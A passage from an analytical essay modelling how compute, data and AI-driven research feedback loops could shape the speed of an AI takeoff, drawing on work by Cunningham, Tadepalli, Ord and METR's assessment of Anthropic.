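A serious limitation of the forecast, which Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, is that it rules out a takeoff driven by software alone, because AI labor can't make up for missing compute. According to Lorica, METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's recent acceleration. That is hard to reconcile with a fixed link between training compute and progress, although extra experiment compute may also have helped. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans too.

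A compute slowdown also matters less if another input is already scarce. The table uses the combined index again, with environments growing 3x a year. In the slowdown, effective compute grows 10x a year through year 2 and about 3.2x a year after that, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale.

| Index | Years to 100%, steady growth | Years to 100%, slowdown | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective compute alone | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
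| With environments, σ = 1 | 5.4 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| With environments, σ = 0.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | Under 0.1 |

With σ at 0.5, the compute slowdown delays full automation by about three weeks, because environments were already limiting progress. A forecaster who added a two-year delay for compute to a separate delay for data would count much of the wait twice. But developers buy chips and environments from the same budget. If a lack of money slowed the growth of environments by the same proportion, to about 1.7x a year, full automation would take 13.5 years.

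## How do separate inputs change the speed of takeoff?

The automation dates given so far depend on growth rates chosen in advance. But AI that gets better at research raises those rates, and a shortage of one input can limit how much progress speeds up.

### The loop condition

Better algorithms (A) raise capability (C), more capable AI adds to research effort (R), and more research effort produces better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this loop can keep speeding up while human labor, compute and data stay fixed, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if

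(return to research) × (response of R to C) × (response of C to A) > 1.

The last two terms are output elasticities. The return to research is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The strength of the loop is the product of the three terms.

If the terms are 1, 0.5 and 0.8, a 10% improvement in algorithms raises capability by about 8% and research effort by about 4%, which improves algorithms by only another 4%. Each round adds less than the one before, so progress slows unless people add inputs from outside.

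A feedback loop with a strength below 1 still speeds up progress. If the responses are constant, training compute is fixed and human research effort grows steadily, the loop multiplies the long-run growth rate of algorithms by 1/(1 − strength). A strength of 0.5 doubles the growth rate, and 0.9 raises it tenfold. The faster growth lasts as long as human effort keeps growing, but the growth rate doesn't keep rising.

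### How fixed data weakens the loop

Data enters through the last term. In the equal-weight CES function with σ at 0.5, capability is

C = 2 / (1/(AT) + 1/D),

and its response to algorithms is D/(D + AT). When effective compute AT equals data D, the response is 0.5. Suppose the return to research is 1 and 1% more capability raises research effort by 3%. The loop then starts at 1 × 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, strong enough to sustain itself. Once AT has doubled, the response is one third and the strength has fallen to 1.

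The table continues this example with training compute and data fixed. It assumes that algorithms twice as good need twice the research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate.

| AT relative to data | Loop strength | Growth rate of algorithms, relative to the start | Growth rate of capability, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.02 | 0.41 |
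| 10 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.11 |

Algorithmic progress speeds up by at most 19% and then slows down. If algorithms initially improve threefold a year, their rate of improvement peaks after about seven months and returns to its original level after 14. Capability growth slows from the beginning, because capability responds less and less to better algorithms, and this outweighs the faster algorithmic progress.

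Under Cobb-Douglas, the response would stay at 0.5 and the loop at 1.5, so progress would keep accelerating. Capability would double in 0.9 years, but with σ at 0.5 it never quite doubles. The difference is much smaller early on, with capability rising by half in 0.6 years under Cobb-Douglas and in 0.9 years with σ at 0.5.

The spurt can also be much larger. Before the loop falls to 1, effective compute can grow ninefold if σ is 0.76 and about 500-fold if σ is 0.9. It can grow elevenfold at σ = 0.5 if data's output elasticity starts at only 5%. At some of these values, AI could automate most research before a shortage of data stopped the acceleration.

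Limited compute can also weaken the loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists limits on compute and data as factors that could slow software progress. If training compute is fixed, better algorithms may raise capability less, as in the min(A, T) example. Fixed experiment compute can limit how much more capable AI speeds up research, which is the limit Whitfill and Wu tried to measure.

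### When AI also helps produce data

The table assumes that better AI adds nothing to the stock of data. If AI helps write tasks and graders, it creates a second loop, in which more capable AI produces more data, which increases capability further. In April 2026, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek derived a condition for networks of such loops, and Cunningham and colleagues apply that condition to AI training.

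The condition uses a matrix with a row and a column for each stock that AI can help increase, such as algorithms, data and compute. Each entry gives the percentage by which additions to one stock rise when another stock grows by 1%. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a single number for the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1. With two stocks, neither of which can sustain acceleration alone, this becomes

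(1 − a)(1 − d) < x · y.

Here *a* is how strongly algorithmic improvements respond to existing algorithms, and *d* is how strongly additions to data respond to existing data. Similarly, *x* is how strongly algorithmic improvements respond to data, and *y* is how strongly additions to data respond to algorithms. If *a* and *d* are both 0.6 and *x* and *y* are both 0.5, the left side is 0.16 and the right side is 0.25. The two stocks then accelerate together, although neither would alone. If better algorithms don't help produce data, *y* is zero and the stocks don't accelerate together, however much data helps algorithms.

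In the CES example, if AI speeds up work on data as much as work on algorithms, the two grow together. A 1% rise in both raises capability by 1%, whatever σ is. The loop then has a strength of 3 instead of 1.5 and does not weaken. When σ is low, the speed of takeoff therefore depends heavily on whether AI can produce the scarce input. The second loop, through data, is probably stronger in programming than in law or finance.

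### When revenue buys compute and data

Developers can also buy what they lack. More capable AI brings in more revenue, and the developer spends it on chips and training material, which raise capability again. The strength of this loop is

(response of revenue to capability) × (response of capability to compute + response of capability to data).

With constant returns and algorithms fixed, the two responses in the second bracket always sum to 1, so a low σ doesn't weaken this loop as long as money can buy both inputs.

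Two earlier figures give a very rough estimate of its strength for a single company. Ten times the training compute has been associated with about 15 more points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and 15 more points have been associated with ten times the revenue. A developer that multiplied its compute by ten would then earn enough to multiply it by ten again, which implies a strength of about 1.

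That probably overstates the causal effect. Revenue also grew because customers gradually adopted AI and developers devoted more compute to serving them. Cunningham and colleagues find little direct evidence of how much capability raises output across the whole economy. They also expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the research loop, since turning revenue into new data centers takes time. The revenue loop could therefore matter a great deal in a takeoff that lasts several years, but it probably matters much less in one that lasts a few months.

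### Is the research loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the three terms of the basic loop. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown roughly threefold a year. A 1% increase in effective compute adds about 0.065 ECI points, where one point is the difference between Anthropic's 2026 models Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. The loop is therefore self-sustaining if one more ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15%.

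To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by spring 2026 Anthropic's staff reported working four times as fast with AI. That is about 9% per point, or a loop strength of roughly 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the return per point has been rising, so the latest points may add more than the 9% average.

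The 15% threshold is uncertain too. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Anson Ho estimated for all stages of training, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the estimated 9%. But part of that improvement may come from better data that developers paid people to make, which a loop running on algorithms alone would not supply. Research inputs may also now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months.

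Budgets can also be used to estimate how research responds to capability. By an older estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, one more ECI point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Under the cost-share rule, the point's effect on total research effort is this percentage times the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers. Even with the 30% figure, that share would have to be about half to reach the threshold. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used 12% of its research and development compute in one week, which suggests that the share was still well below half in the summer of 2026.

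Returns from running more AI researchers may also diminish quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about what a large company could do with many agents.

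### Narrow and broad capability

The loop requires AI to be good at improving algorithms, but not at medicine or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate a narrow capability, which feeds back into research, from a broad one, which determines economic output. The narrow capability can accelerate without the broad one.

Broad capability accelerates only if algorithmic progress speeds up faster than its effect on broad capability shrinks. Suppose each 1% improvement in algorithms raises their growth rate by 0.2% but reduces the effect of the next 1% improvement on broad capability by 0.3%. Algorithmic progress then accelerates while the growth of broad capability slows.

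Data shortages could cause such a fall. For example, if σ is 0.5 in the CES function and the stock of legal training material is fixed, each 1% improvement in algorithms lowers the response of legal ability by 0.5% when effective compute equals data, and by almost 1% when effective compute is far more abundant than data. Even a strong feedback loop in AI research would then have little effect on legal work.

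A forecaster could therefore expect a fast takeoff when measuring AI research and a slow one when measuring all cognitive tasks. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, especially in software and mathematics, where results are easy to check. They also think it could spread, because a system that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far less data, which would ease the data limit in every domain.

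### Tadepalli's two requirements

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is now, while Tadepalli studies what happens as AI takes over more research tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, but the usual models imply this because they measure all research in a single unit. Tadepalli's model instead splits AI progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is the research output from each unit of compute on those tasks.

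A fast takeoff requires AI's efficiency and capability to both improve quickly enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit total output. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks, so AI does less work on each.

Tadepalli calculates a return for each part, and acceleration is self-sustaining only if both returns exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research inputs, both continuously compounded:

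0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

The capability return compares research inputs with the rate at which the share of tasks that only people can do is shrinking:

1.157 / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) = 3.45,

where 0.61 is the assumed σ between research tasks. The shrinkage rate of 1.157 comes from METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software, and estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work.

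All these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values.

| Outcome | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 (self-sustaining acceleration) | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

The ranges were chosen to span the published estimates, so Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80% of simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none accelerate, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

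An efficiency return of 1.07 is compatible with a loop strength of 0.6 today, because people still supply much of the research effort, which makes the loop weaker. In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually supplies nearly all of that effort, so the loop's strength approaches the lower of the two returns.

The model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out limits from training and experiment compute. In an appendix, Tadepalli considers counting experiment compute as a research input, which raises input growth from 0.86 to 1.15. The efficiency return would then be 0.8, too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

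The model has no term for data, so its growth rates include past improvements in data. If better data supplied a tenth of the efficiency gains and then stopped improving, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to 0.96. Other omissions could instead make acceleration more likely. The model excludes the possibility that AI does every research task, and it represents research judgment that surpasses any human's only as higher efficiency.

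### The time each round takes

Equations like these treat feedback as continuous, so when the feedback is strong enough, capability becomes infinite by a definite date. Nobody expects that to happen literally, but the equations also understate how long each round of feedback takes, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) calls the generation time. If the generation time cannot fall below some minimum, progress can still be faster than exponential, but capability cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however large the gain from each round.

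Suppose every generation of AI doubles the speed of research and the first takes 12 months to build. If all the work speeds up, ten generations take 24 months. If three of the 12 months are a training run that never gets shorter, ten generations take 48 months, and from then on each takes slightly more than three months. Better algorithms can also shorten training, but Ord expects training time to reach a minimum eventually.

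The AI Futures forecasters made a similar correction in August 2026. In their earlier model, algorithmic improvements raised capability immediately. The revised model simulates the leading developer's training run, because a company has to train a model with the new methods before it benefits from them. This change made takeoff somewhat slower in their forecasts and very fast takeoffs less likely.

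Data collection can also add to the generation time. If a new model needs harder tasks in fields where AI cannot write them, the developer has to find experts, whose contracts usually last at least three months. The developer can do some of this work while the previous model is still training, but it may not know which tasks the next model needs until it has tested the previous one.

### Spurt or sustained acceleration at Anthropic?

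The best evidence on current acceleration is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, for which METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an article on an AI news site. The article reports that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

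Including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Progress can double in speed without a self-sustaining loop. By the formula above, a loop with a strength of 0.5 would eventually double the rate at which algorithms improve, and the 0.6 implied by Cunningham and colleagues' calculation would more than double it. Such an acceleration could last for years and still level off. It would also depend on outside inputs such as research compute, which was growing quickly at Anthropic during the period METR studied.

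The AI Futures forecasters interpret the report to mean that AI alone has sped up progress 1.7-fold, which allows another rough check. If algorithmic progress is proportional to research effort and AI gave no help 16 ECI points earlier, each point raised research effort by 3.4% on average. The latest points could have reached the 15% threshold only if the whole gain came within the last four. The average would be higher if much of the progress came from compute, because AI must then have sped up algorithmic research by more than 1.7-fold. The check doesn't rule out a self-sustaining loop, but it suggests that one would have to be very recent.

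A temporary spurt could look the same so far. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. That gain could fade once developers have scaled up RL. METR also thinks factors other than AI help probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. About a year of faster progress is too short to tell these cases apart. In the example with fixed data, algorithmic progress stayed above its starting pace for 14 months before the shortage slowed it.

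METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which is evidence against a brief spurt. Its staff had access to internal data on pretraining, RL and training compute, so this judgment deserves more weight than outside guesses. But outsiders cannot check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The judgment is also based largely on well-specified tasks, where a shortage of training material is least likely to appear.
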